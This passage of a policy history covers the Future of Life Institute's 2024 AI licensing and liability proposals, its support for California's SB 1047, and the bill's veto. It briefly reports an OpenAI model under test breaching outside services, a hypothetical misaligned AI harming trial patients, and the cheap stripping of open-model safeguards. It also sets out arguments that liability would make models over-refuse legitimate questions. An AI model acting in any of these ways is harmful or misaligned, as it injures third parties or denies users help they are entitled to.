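FLI responded on June 17 with *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), 26 pages of recommendations. It accepted that deferring to committees was normal, but objected that the committees would now develop frameworks that might later become bills, while companies released stronger models every few months and the November election could change the Senate's priorities and members. FLI also pointed out that a system used in schools, banks, hospitals and the military doesn't belong to any single committee. The working group had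 given this as its own reason for existing, so it was odd to return the subject to the committees.

The worry about the election proved correct. Republicans won the majority, and in January 2025 Schumer, the roadmap's most powerful sponsor, lost control of the Senate's agenda.

### A license to distribute

FLI's proposed licensing scheme covered advanced general-purpose AI systems and left narrow AI to existing regulators. The developer of a general-purpose system above certain thresholds would submit it to independent auditors, who would be government employees or government-accredited outsiders with no financial stake in the result. As in Tegmark's 2023 plan, the developer would have to prove that the system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public. A developer that did so would receive a license to distribute the system. If the auditors found a significant unresolved risk, they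 could block the release.

FLI's proposal would have let accredited private auditors keep a product off the market. This power is unusual, since a financial auditor gives an opinion and investors or regulators decide what to do about it. FLI did not say who would pay the auditors or how a developer could appeal.

Proving net benefit would also be difficult. Drug regulators weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks for a particular disease, but a chatbot has no particular use on which to base such a comparison. FLI conceded that no established benchmarks could determine a model's capacity for hazardous behavior without extensive testing. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so the outcome would depend on what evidence the auditors chose to accept.

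In 2023 Tegmark wanted auditors to review a developer's safety plans before training. The 2024 license applied to distribution, so a company could apparently train a model and use it internally without one. This gap looks more serious now than it did then. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (July 2026), Porcaro described how an OpenAI model under test with few safeguards caused at least four breaches of outside services. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize it was responsible for one of them. A license for distribution would not have covered that test, but FLI's liability rules might have, because they also applied to development.

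FLI proposed a "hub and spoke" arrangement to run the system. The hub would be the central authority that Tegmark had asked for in 2023, and the spokes would be the existing agencies it advised. FLI's model was the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which began as a directorate of the Department of Homeland Security and later gained more independence. The AI agency could similarly start inside the Commerce or Energy Department, which would be quicker than building one from nothing. CISA is a reasonable precedent for the agency's structure but a poor one for its powers, because it mostly advises private companies and can order them to do very little.

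FLI also asked for legal protection for employees, contractors and outsiders who report unsafe practices, because it was unclear whether existing whistleblower laws for consumer products would cover them.

A system would need an audit and a license if it exceeded any one of these thresholds:

- 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute
- 100 billion parameters
- 2 trillion tokens of training data
- a set score on a specified test of capability or risk

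FLI offered the numbers as examples rather than draft statutory text, putting "e.g." in front of them and describing them in a footnote as rough levels. It chose 10²⁵ FLOP to match the European Union's AI Act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used 10²⁶, ten times as much. FLI estimated that fewer than ten existing systems were above 10²⁵.

### Who pays for the harm

Under ordinary American law, a person whom an AI system injures must usually show that the developer was negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care. FLI wanted Congress to change this for larger models, again with example numbers:

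| Training compute | Rule | Can the developer escape by showing it was careful? |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or equivalent capability | Strict liability | No |
| 10²³ to 10²⁵ FLOP | Rebuttable presumption of negligence | Yes, but it must prove reasonable care |
| Below 10²³ FLOP | Existing law | Usually, and the injured person must prove carelessness |

The middle tier reverses the burden of proof. FLI argued that the developer knows what testing it did before release, while the injured person would struggle to find out.

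FLI also wanted joint and several liability, under which an injured person can collect the full damages from any one of the responsible parties. Suppose a startup builds a medical chatbot on a large developer's model, the chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and a court sets damages at $1 million. If both companies are liable, the patient can collect the whole sum from the developer, which can then try to recover the startup's share. The patient doesn't have to work out which company made the mistake. If the startup is bankrupt, the developer pays the full $1 million, so developers would have a good reason to choose their customers carefully.

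Neither rule would help a victim who never learns that AI was involved. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of a criminal who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim would still have to connect the theft to the model, and many victims could not.

FLI's last proposed change concerned Section 230, which Tegmark had already asked Congress to clarify. Its protection covers only information that "another information content provider" supplies. With a chatbot, the provider is not obvious, because the user writes the prompt and the system writes the answer. FLI proposed amending the definition so that the operator of a generative AI system always counts as the provider of its output. This would settle the question, but it would also count the operator as the provider when the system accurately summarizes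 someone else's false statement, which is closer to what search engines do.

### Two models under FLI's rules

The example numbers are easiest to judge by applying them. Take two models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens, one with 8 billion parameters and the other with 400 billion. Both resemble models in Meta's Llama 3 family. At six operations per parameter per token, their training compute is:

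6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

6 × (400 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Test | 8-billion model | 400-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP? | No | Yes |
| More than 100 billion parameters? | No | Yes |
| More than 2 trillion tokens? | Yes | Yes |
| License needed? | Yes, on the token test alone | Yes |
| Liability | Presumed negligence | Strict |

FLI clearly had models like the large one in mind. The small one runs on a good gaming computer and was trained with about a fourteenth of the threshold amount of compute, but it would still need an independent audit and a license before anyone could distribute it.

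The reason for the token test is that developers can make a small model much better by training it on more data, and a compute threshold alone would miss such a model. But 2 trillion tokens was a low threshold even in 2024. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, released that April, has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, using about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. It would have needed a license even though it fell below both of FLI's liability tiers. The parameter test would have covered BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter model that a large volunteer collaboration of researchers released in 2022. So FLI's estimate of fewer than ten systems holds only for the compute test, and all the tests together would have covered many more.

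The same thresholds appear in other parts of FLI's plan. Developers above them would have to share documentation with a new information center on AI risks and train their models on chips that can report their location and be switched off in an emergency. FLI also referred to the thresholds when it explained which systems were "equivalent in capability" to those above 10²⁵ FLOP. Read literally, this could mean that the 8-billion model faces strict liability as well, though FLI can hardly have intended that.

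FLI said that less capable systems should face lighter requirements and that developers could do part of the assessment in-house for some systems, so the small model might have had an easy audit. Congress could also have raised the token threshold to 20 trillion with one amendment. But legislators and their staff interpret a proposal partly through its numbers, and with these numbers the scheme would have been much broader than the surrounding text described.

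### Is training a large model "abnormally dangerous"?

FLI justified strict liability by pointing out that American courts have long applied it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. FLI took its test for these activities from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A risk can be highly significant because the harm is likely or, as with nuclear power plants, because it would be very severe.

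FLI cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers to show that the risk was foreseeable. About half of them gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. FLI also pointed to abilities that developers had not expected their models to have as evidence that care was not enough.

However, the survey asked about future advanced AI, while the proposed rule would have applied to models that already existed. FLI wrote elsewhere in the same document that current models had not yet significantly increased anyone's ability to launch a biological attack. It also accepted evidence that closed models were about as useful as a search engine for finding dangerous information. A defendant could cite both passages. FLI also described the risks as ones that "cannot be anticipated", which is hard to reconcile with a test that requires them to be foreseeable. It could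 reply that someone using explosives can foresee flying debris without knowing which rock will hit which window. That argument works for cyberattacks, which people can already describe, but it is less convincing for harms that nobody has thought of yet.

FLI argued that training such models was not in common usage because only a handful of companies could afford to do it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for advanced AI, agrees that training and deploying frontier models is clearly not in common usage. But the number of companies may not settle the matter, because the Restatement's official comments treat electric power lines as in common usage even where a single company runs them, since they reach nearly every building. ChatGPT already had more than 100 million weekly users. FLI would answer that the dangerous activity is training the models, but most injuries would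 happen through their use.

Ramakrishnan adds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the common usage requirement will become harder to meet as more developers learn to build dangerous models. Shavell (2018) calls the requirement a serious policy mistake, since it exempts dangerous activities just because they are common.

Another obstacle is that courts rarely hold the maker of a dangerous object strictly liable once the maker has sold it. They have mostly treated guns this way, reasoning that the danger lies in the misuse, not the sale. Many of the AI disasters people worry about also involve someone misusing a model after its release.

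FLI's claim is therefore weak as a description of existing law. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues that the doctrine fits AI, partly because developers admit they do not know what their technology can do. But even Weil wrote that treating a software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation". After the OpenAI breaches of 2026, Porcaro also argued for applying the doctrine, but admitted that the case was no "slam-dunk" because it developed around injuries and property damage rather than stolen data.

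FLI was asking for a statute, and Ramakrishnan accepts that legislatures can impose strict liability on dangerous AI capabilities whatever the Restatement requires, but he thinks they shouldn't. In his example, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though the model only taught well. He argues that AI companies collect only part of the benefit when their models help people, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they will make the models refuse too often, for example when a patient asks about a safe dose.

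In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that the government should subsidize AI's benefits rather than exempt developers from liability for harm. He also argues that negligence law rewards only well-established precautions. Strict liability would give developers a reason to invent new ones, which matters because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI reliably safe. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not make models less over-cautious, since even a heavily subsidized company saves money each time its model refuses a risky question.

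Ramakrishnan seems right about everyday misuse, where sensible precautions exist and a court can check whether a company took them. Weil's argument is stronger for rare and novel disasters. FLI did not distinguish between these cases. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity traditionally covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, which might exclude bad medical advice, but FLI did not say whether it wanted to keep this limit.

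No liability rule can fully cover a very large disaster, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his example, a misaligned AI system running a clinical trial causes 100 people $100,000 of harm each, and a jury finds that deploying it also carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. He would also require insurance, with coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. FLI asked for neither, so its plan would have to rely on licensing to prevent the worst disasters.

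Aguirre set out a more careful version of the liability regime in an appendix to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay he later revised and retitled. That version applies strict liability to systems that are at once highly general, capable and autonomous. Developers could return to ordinary fault-based liability through safe harbors, for instance by showing that the expected harm was negligible. The 8-billion-parameter model would probably avoid strict liability.

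### Large firms, open models and rough measures

The most common objection to licensing was the one Casado had made in 2023, that it would protect the large companies it was meant to restrain. Although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is broadly favorable to governing AI through its hardware, it warns that such rules can "prop up the powerful". Liability has the same effect, since a large company can more easily survive a lawsuit or buy insurance. But *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites scholars who expect the industry to tend toward monopoly regardless.

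FLI replied that the strictest rules would apply only to the most advanced systems, which small developers could not afford to train anyway. This is a good answer for the 400-billion-parameter model but not for the 8-billion-parameter one. FLI also accepted that the cost of training would concentrate power, and proposed "public options": publicly funded models and computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. These might well help academics, but they would do less for a startup waiting for an auditor.

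Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, distrusted licensing for a different reason. She predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which licensed companies carried on as before without facing real liability, according to The Verge's *The Senate's hearing on AI regulation was dangerously friendly*. FLI's combination of measures addresses her objection better than it addresses Casado's. FLI did not propose making a license a defense in court, so a licensed developer of a system above 10²⁵ FLOP would still pay for the harm the system caused.

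The argument over open models, whose weights anyone can download, modify and run, is harder to resolve. Tegmark had already warned that a developer cannot take such a model back, and FLI added that users can easily remove the safeguards. FLI wanted auditors to assume that someone would remove them and retrain the model, and to hold back the weights if the result could be dangerous. It also wanted developers to be held responsible for taking "all reasonable measures" to prevent retraining for illegal purposes.

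The audit rule makes sense, but under it auditors could approve a closed model because its safeguards work and then reject the open release of the same model. As capabilities grew, the rule would probably end the open release of frontier models. Strict liability would also discourage open release, since developers could be liable for copies they cannot see or control. A month after FLI's reply, Meta released the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which would have been above the strict liability threshold. FLI seems not to have noticed that its "reasonable measures" standard for open models was weaker than the strict liability it wanted for the largest models.

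FLI thought people often overstated how much open models spread power. But in August 2026, companies and organizations including Amazon and the Linux Foundation signed an open letter arguing that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Ramakrishnan adds that once many powerful models are available, releasing another may help defenders more than attackers. Still, *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which rejects a simple choice between open and closed AI, agrees with FLI that developers cannot recall open models and that users can get around their safeguards. It also reports that open models are rapidly catching up with closed ones, which increases both the benefits and the risks.

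Critics also doubted that compute was a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as the best first filter available because it correlates with capability and regulators can check it early. But they don't think it should be the only basis for deciding what precautions a developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) goes further, calling compute a "very imperfect proxy" that should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A small specialized model, for instance, can be dangerous even if it uses little compute.

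FLI largely agreed, which is why it wanted several tests. But for ordinary language models, compute can be calculated from the number of parameters and training tokens, so testing those separately adds little information. The extra tests mostly catch models with less compute. Only the benchmark test measures something different, and FLI admitted that benchmarks for dangerous behavior were immature. With more tests, fewer dangerous models avoid licensing, but more harmless ones need a license.

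FLI's licensing plan follows the experts' advice in one respect, since compute only triggers an audit and the auditors decide about release. Its liability plan does not, because a developer that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could defend itself by proving that it was careful, while one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could not, even if its model was safer. FLI's exception for systems of equivalent capability can move models into the stricter tier but not out of it.

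### The bills FLI backed and what Congress passed

FLI also supported several narrower bills. It favored the NO FAKES Act, a proposal to protect people's voices and likenesses from deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. FLI wanted the bill changed to clarify when AI developers would be liable. It also wanted everyone from the developer to the user to be liable for deepfakes, and cloud companies to cut off customers they knew were making harmful ones.

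FLI backed the AI Labeling Act, which would require clear and permanent notices on AI-generated content. It conceded that determined people can remove watermarks and that a label does little for the victim of a fake sexual image. It also asked for hidden data identifying the model that made each item, so that victims and the police could trace the item.

The ENFORCE Act would have let the Commerce Department control exports of AI systems as well as chips. FLI supported it on condition that it be amended so that publishing a model's weights online could count as an export, since otherwise a company could avoid the controls by doing so. The amendment would also have given the government power over open models inside the United States.

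After the election, FLI asked for much less. On November 21, it and 10 other groups signed a letter to the leaders of both chambers, urging Congress to finish work on three pairs of bills that committees had already approved. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, published the letter (SIIA (2024)). One pair, the CREATE AI Act in each chamber, would have given researchers access to computing power. Another would have secured long-term support for the government's work on AI testing and standards, and the third would have set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. None of the bills would have required developers to get a license or changed who is liable for harm, which made it possible for a trade group to sign alongside Encode Justice, the Center for AI Policy and a Catholic lobby. The letter does not show who organized or drafted it.

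All six bills died when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, as did the ENFORCE Act, the AI Labeling Act and the NO FAKES Act. The DEFIANCE Act, which FLI had cited with approval, would have let victims of sexual deepfakes sue. It passed the Senate in July 2024 but never got a vote in the House. Congress also did not approve the $32 billion a year that the senators had sought.

The annual defense bill that Congress passed in December 2024 included a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. FLI had asked for a firmer measure, a legal requirement to keep nuclear launch systems separate from the military's new AI-assisted command network. Many others also wanted humans in charge of nuclear weapons, so the provision is poor evidence of FLI's influence.

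## 2024: support for California's SB 1047

On February 7, 2024, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act. It would have made the developers of the most expensive AI models take precautions against a short list of disasters. Both houses of the California legislature passed it in late August, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) called a feat that had eluded the U.S. Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. FLI supported the bill, asked for changes to it and urged Newsom to sign it, but was not one of its sponsors.

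### Which models and which harms

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that went to Newsom, applied only to very large models. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered fine-tuned versions of those models, meaning versions trained further on new data, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the 8-billion- and 400-billion-parameter models that would have needed a license under FLI's federal plan, because both fell below the 10²⁶ threshold.

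From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the compute thresholds every year, subject to approval by a new Board of Frontier Models. The board's nine members were to include experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and one person each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation unless the legislature passed another law.

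The precautions concerned only "critical harms". These included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. They also included harm on the same scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same act by a person would be a crime, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

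### What a developer had to do

Before training began, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. It would publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous information redacted, and the attorney general could request the full version.

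SB 1047 required a developer with a finished model to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep enough records for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The bill therefore restricted a company's internal use of a model, which FLI's proposed federal license apparently did not.

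Starting in 2026, the bill would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance for the attorney general. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, within 72 hours of learning of them.

Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state labor commissioner that their company was breaking the law, or punish them for doing so. The same protections covered reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to apply. Contractors and unpaid advisers were also protected. Companies had to set up an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who used it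 a monthly update.

The bill also required cloud companies to record the identity and payment method of any customer who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, find out whether the customer planned to train one, and be able to shut down the customer's work.

The attorney general could sue over any violation and ask a court to order the developer to fix it. For breaches of the safety rules, the attorney general could seek to fine the developer only if the violation had harmed people or property or was an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. A developer that had spent $100 million on computing power would risk a fine of up to $10 million the first time and $30 million the next. These sums are small beside a $500 million disaster,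 but the state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

A court judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care would have considered how good its protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similar models. The comparison would have given companies a reason to keep up with their most careful competitor.

The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for researchers and smaller companies that would preferably be housed within the University of California. A 14-member consortium would design it, but only after the legislature budgeted money for it.

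### What Wiener gave up

Wiener weakened the bill in August to get it through the Assembly. He dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office that would have overseen developers, and left enforcement to the attorney general. He also removed the threat of perjury charges against executives who lied in their safety filings. Finally, he replaced the requirement that developers give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe with a duty to take reasonable care, a standard that courts have applied for centuries.

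The biggest concession removed the attorney general's power to seek a fine for a careless safety plan before anyone got hurt. Anthropic asked for this change, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), which described it as a significant loss of protection. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic also got several of its other amendments and became more supportive. Anthropic eventually wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs".

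The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on June 18, contains the text as it stood two months earlier. The final bill differed from it in these ways:

| | June text | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
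| False statements in safety filings | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability only |
| Oversight | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | Attorney general, with a nine-member board approving rules |
| Audits | From 2028, an auditor's certificate needed before release | From 2026, a yearly audit that could not itself block release |
| Fines for breaking the safety rules | For any violation | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
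| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10²⁵ operations | The same, plus a cost above $10 million |
| Prices for models and cloud computing | Public price lists, no discrimination | No rule |

As the bill stood in June, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. This was very close to the license that FLI proposed to Congress the day before the hearing. The committee's staff wrote that month that the bill did not create a state licensing regime for AI, which was true in the sense that no state official would have approved models. The final bill let auditors criticize a developer but not block a release.

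### What FLI did

In California, a bill's sponsors are usually outside groups that help draft it and organize support. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a San Francisco research nonprofit; Encode Justice, which had written to Congress with FLI in 2023; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power. The last group had wanted the pricing rules that Wiener later dropped.

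The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), prepared for the bill's hearing on April 2, lists FLI as one of several dozen supporters. The committee's staff quoted the pause letter at length as evidence that the risks were serious, and described the Asilomar principles, which the legislature had endorsed in 2018. The Assembly's staff copied both passages in June. US senators had mostly rejected the letter, but it was now part of the official case for SB 1047. Neither the bill nor its sponsors asked for a pause.

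In its letter to the committee, FLI also asked Wiener for three changes. First, it wanted the bill to count property damage from weapons as well as deaths, and to remove the $500 million threshold for cyberattacks and autonomous crimes, because a developer could hardly measure future damage so precisely in a test. Second, it wanted independent audits, since big companies "should not be grading their own homework". Third, it wanted limits on private donations to CalCompute, which would probably come from the companies the bill regulated.

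FLI got one of the three changes it sought. The Assembly committee made audits mandatory in June, two months after the Senate committee's staff had suggested doing so and quoted FLI's letter in support. The final bill kept the $500 million threshold and let the University of California take private donations for CalCompute without any special limits. The audit requirement is the clearest sign of FLI's influence on the text of SB 1047, but it is not proof, because the Assembly staff did not credit FLI and independent audits were already a common proposal.

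The Assembly committee's June list of supporters doesn't include the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The omission was probably due to paperwork, because FLI praised the bill in its newsletter that month.

FLI did most of its public campaigning in the last six weeks. On August 20 its outreach team published *SB 1047* (2024), which answered nine common questions about the amended bill. Tegmark discussed the bill on the program *Rich on Tech*, and the news site Semafor quoted Aguirre. In its newsletter *California's AI Safety Bill Heads to Governor's Desk*, from around the end of August, FLI listed endorsements from Elon Musk, Bengio and the Los Angeles Times editorial board, and complained that much of the opposition relied on misleading or inaccurate information.

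In September Aguirre published an op-ed in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, arguing that AI had to be safe to be sustainable because "the risks imperil the benefits". FLI asked its newsletter readers to take action, made two videos about support for the bill, and paid for an advertisement addressed to Newsom. FLI wrote in the advertisement that the world looked to California for groundbreaking AI and that he could help make it safe, ending with "Sign SB1047 today." It did not mention extinction or a pause. The advertisement probably counted toward FLI's limited lobbying allowance.

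FLI was one of many groups that took a position on the bill. Other supporters included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Among the opponents, OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Fortune. The Assembly's list of opponents included the Flasher Barricade Association, which represents companies that put up barriers around roadworks.

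### Would it have ended open models?

The most damaging criticism came from Fei-Fei Li, a well-known AI researcher at Stanford. According to *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), Li argued that the bill would "shackle open-source development" because nobody would want to build on a model that its maker might have to switch off. She argued that universities would suffer most because they rely on open models.

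FLI answered in its explainer that the shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's control, which exempted most open-source models. This was correct for the final bill but less clear when Li first objected. At that time, one line of the text limited the rule to copies the developer controlled, but the line about the original model did not include that limit. Wiener fixed the inconsistency in August.

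The duty of reasonable care was the main constraint on open models. According to Brookings, people can remove the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well decide that a company had been careless if it released a dangerous model whose safeguards were so easy to remove. Bengio accepted this consequence, arguing that open models could cause irreversible harm and that banning illegal activity in the terms of service would not prevent it.

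The Assembly's staff saw a related problem with fine-tuning. OpenAI had said that its models began to change their behavior after 50 to 100 training examples, or about 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A third party could therefore alter a released model with very little computing power. Under the bill, the original developer remained responsible until the third party had used nearly a third as much computing power as the original training. The staff doubted that any developer could guarantee a model's safety across that range of fine-tuning.

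The final text made this more confusing. Read literally, it held the original developer responsible for a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy stripped of its safeguards for $2.50 would not have qualified. This looks like a drafting mistake. A court could perhaps have worked around it, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications before releasing the original model.

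### Models or uses?

Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill. Industry critics, including the California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations, objected that it regulated the development of AI rather than harmful or high-risk uses. The Chamber also said the bill held developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat on the House Science Committee, thought Wiener was focusing on hypothetical risks instead of demonstrable ones like discrimination and deepfakes. Wiener replied that other bills dealt with many of the demonstrable risks.

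Regulating uses works well for products such as hiring software, because the employer who uses it is easy to find and has a business to lose. It works badly for weapons of mass destruction, which are already illegal to build, because someone who plans to release a virus will not comply with requirements such as filing a risk assessment. If a model can help that person, the developer is best placed to find out beforehand.

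Supporters also emphasized how much discretion the bill gave companies. FLI pointed out that developers would write their own protocols, and The Nation (2024) published a similar defense. This flexibility countered the criticism that the bill was heavy-handed, but it also made the bill less certain to work. A developer could write a vague protocol and follow it, and until something went wrong, the attorney general's main remedy would be to persuade a court that the company had not taken reasonable care.

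### Was size a good test?

The Chamber of Commerce's coalition predicted that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the threshold was too broad and too narrow, because a small model built by a criminal could be more dangerous than a large one built by a responsible company.

Wiener defended the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by arguing that nobody had yet trained a model that large. The biggest existing models had used about 10²⁵, and safety testers had found warning signs in them but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could know in advance whether models ten times that size would be dangerous, so it was reasonable to start testing there. Aguirre made a more modest defense, telling the Associated Press that operation counts were one of the best measures available for now.

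The annual updates addressed part of the objection, but the fixed $100 million floor limited how much they could help. At the bill's figures, $100 million bought 10²⁶ operations. If the price of computing halved, it would buy 2 × 10²⁶, and a developer could train a model with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for $75 million without having to comply. The agency could not bring this model under the bill by lowering the compute threshold, because the model would still fall below the dollar floor. The Assembly's staff recognized that the legislature might have to change the dollar figure later.

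Wiener had added the dollar floor partly to protect small companies as computing became cheaper. The goal was sensible, but the floor made the bill's coverage depend as much on what a developer could spend as on how dangerous its model was.

### Would it have hurt startups?

Li warned that the bill would harm "budding coders and entrepreneurs", and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, said that it would expose new developers to severe penalties. Wiener and FLI replied by citing the $100 million threshold. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, which FLI recommended to its readers, said that, apart from some whistleblower protections, the law did not apply to anyone who was below the dollar thresholds and did not rent out very large computing clusters.

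They were right about the legal duties. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that the bill applied to fine-tuning regardless of cost. Before August, the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models, but it did require at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning. If 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million, 3 × 10²⁵ would cost about $30 million, which few startups could afford.

The indirect effects were a fairer concern. A startup that built its product on a free model from Meta would have had no duties under SB 1047, but it would have lost its supplier if Meta had decided the next release was too risky. Supporters mostly did not address this possibility. It is hard to say how likely it was, because existing negligence law already gave Meta some reason to be careful.

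### A patchwork of state laws

CalChamber (2024) argued in April that the federal government was already addressing AI safety, and its coalition warned that inconsistent state laws would further fragment US regulation. OpenAI added that national security risks were a federal matter. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Lofgren and former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked Wiener and the Assembly for the improvements but still saw substantial problems with how the bill was constructed.

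Bengio (2024) also preferred federal rules, but wrote that Congress was gridlocked. Wiener said he would welcome a strong federal law that overrode his own, and the bill did not apply where federal law preempted it. FLI took much the same view in June, when it presented the bill as a way to make progress while Congress was stalled.

The critics had a good point about confusion between state and federal standards. But the bill's drafters had borrowed the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's executive order and told developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute. No other state had a comparable law in 2024, so the patchwork of state laws that critics predicted did not yet exist.

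### Claims that misdescribed the bill

Opponents made the worst errors. The earlier text required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean full certainty, but some critics said that developers would have to guarantee or prove that no possible use of their models could cause a catastrophe. Y Combinator promoted the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse". The crime at issue was perjury, which in California means deliberately stating something one knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime.

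The Chamber of Commerce's "catch-22" claim was closer to the truth. The Chamber said that developers had to certify a model as safe before training it, which was impossible because the model did not yet exist. Senate staff replied that a developer only had to decide whether it could make that finding, and if not, it could still train the model under safeguards. But Assembly staff agreed that the provision was confusing, and the committee removed it in June.

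FLI's explainer was much more accurate, but it also had some mistakes. FLI wrote that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent threat, but a developer that retaliated against a whistleblower could have faced one under the state's labor code. The explainer also gave the impression that $500 million of damage from a biological or nuclear weapon would count as a critical harm. The bill's definition required mass casualties for such weapons, which FLI knew because it had complained about that requirement in April. The Board of Frontier Models would also have had to approve the agency's rules, not just advise on them.

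The Brookings commentary, which corrected other people's errors, wrongly said that the attorney general could now sue only after a critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The final text limited most fines in that way but left intact the power to seek a court order, which would have been the state's main way of acting before a disaster. FLI's explainer described this correctly.

### The votes and the veto

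The state Senate passed the bill on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on August 28 by 48 to 16, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), and the Senate accepted the amendments the next day. At least two of the 48 Assembly members who voted for the bill were Republicans.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29 (Newsom 2024). He objected to how it worked, but he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe and that California might well have to act alone if Congress did not. He thus rejected the argument that AI safety should be left to the federal government.

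Newsom objected first that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Finally, he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

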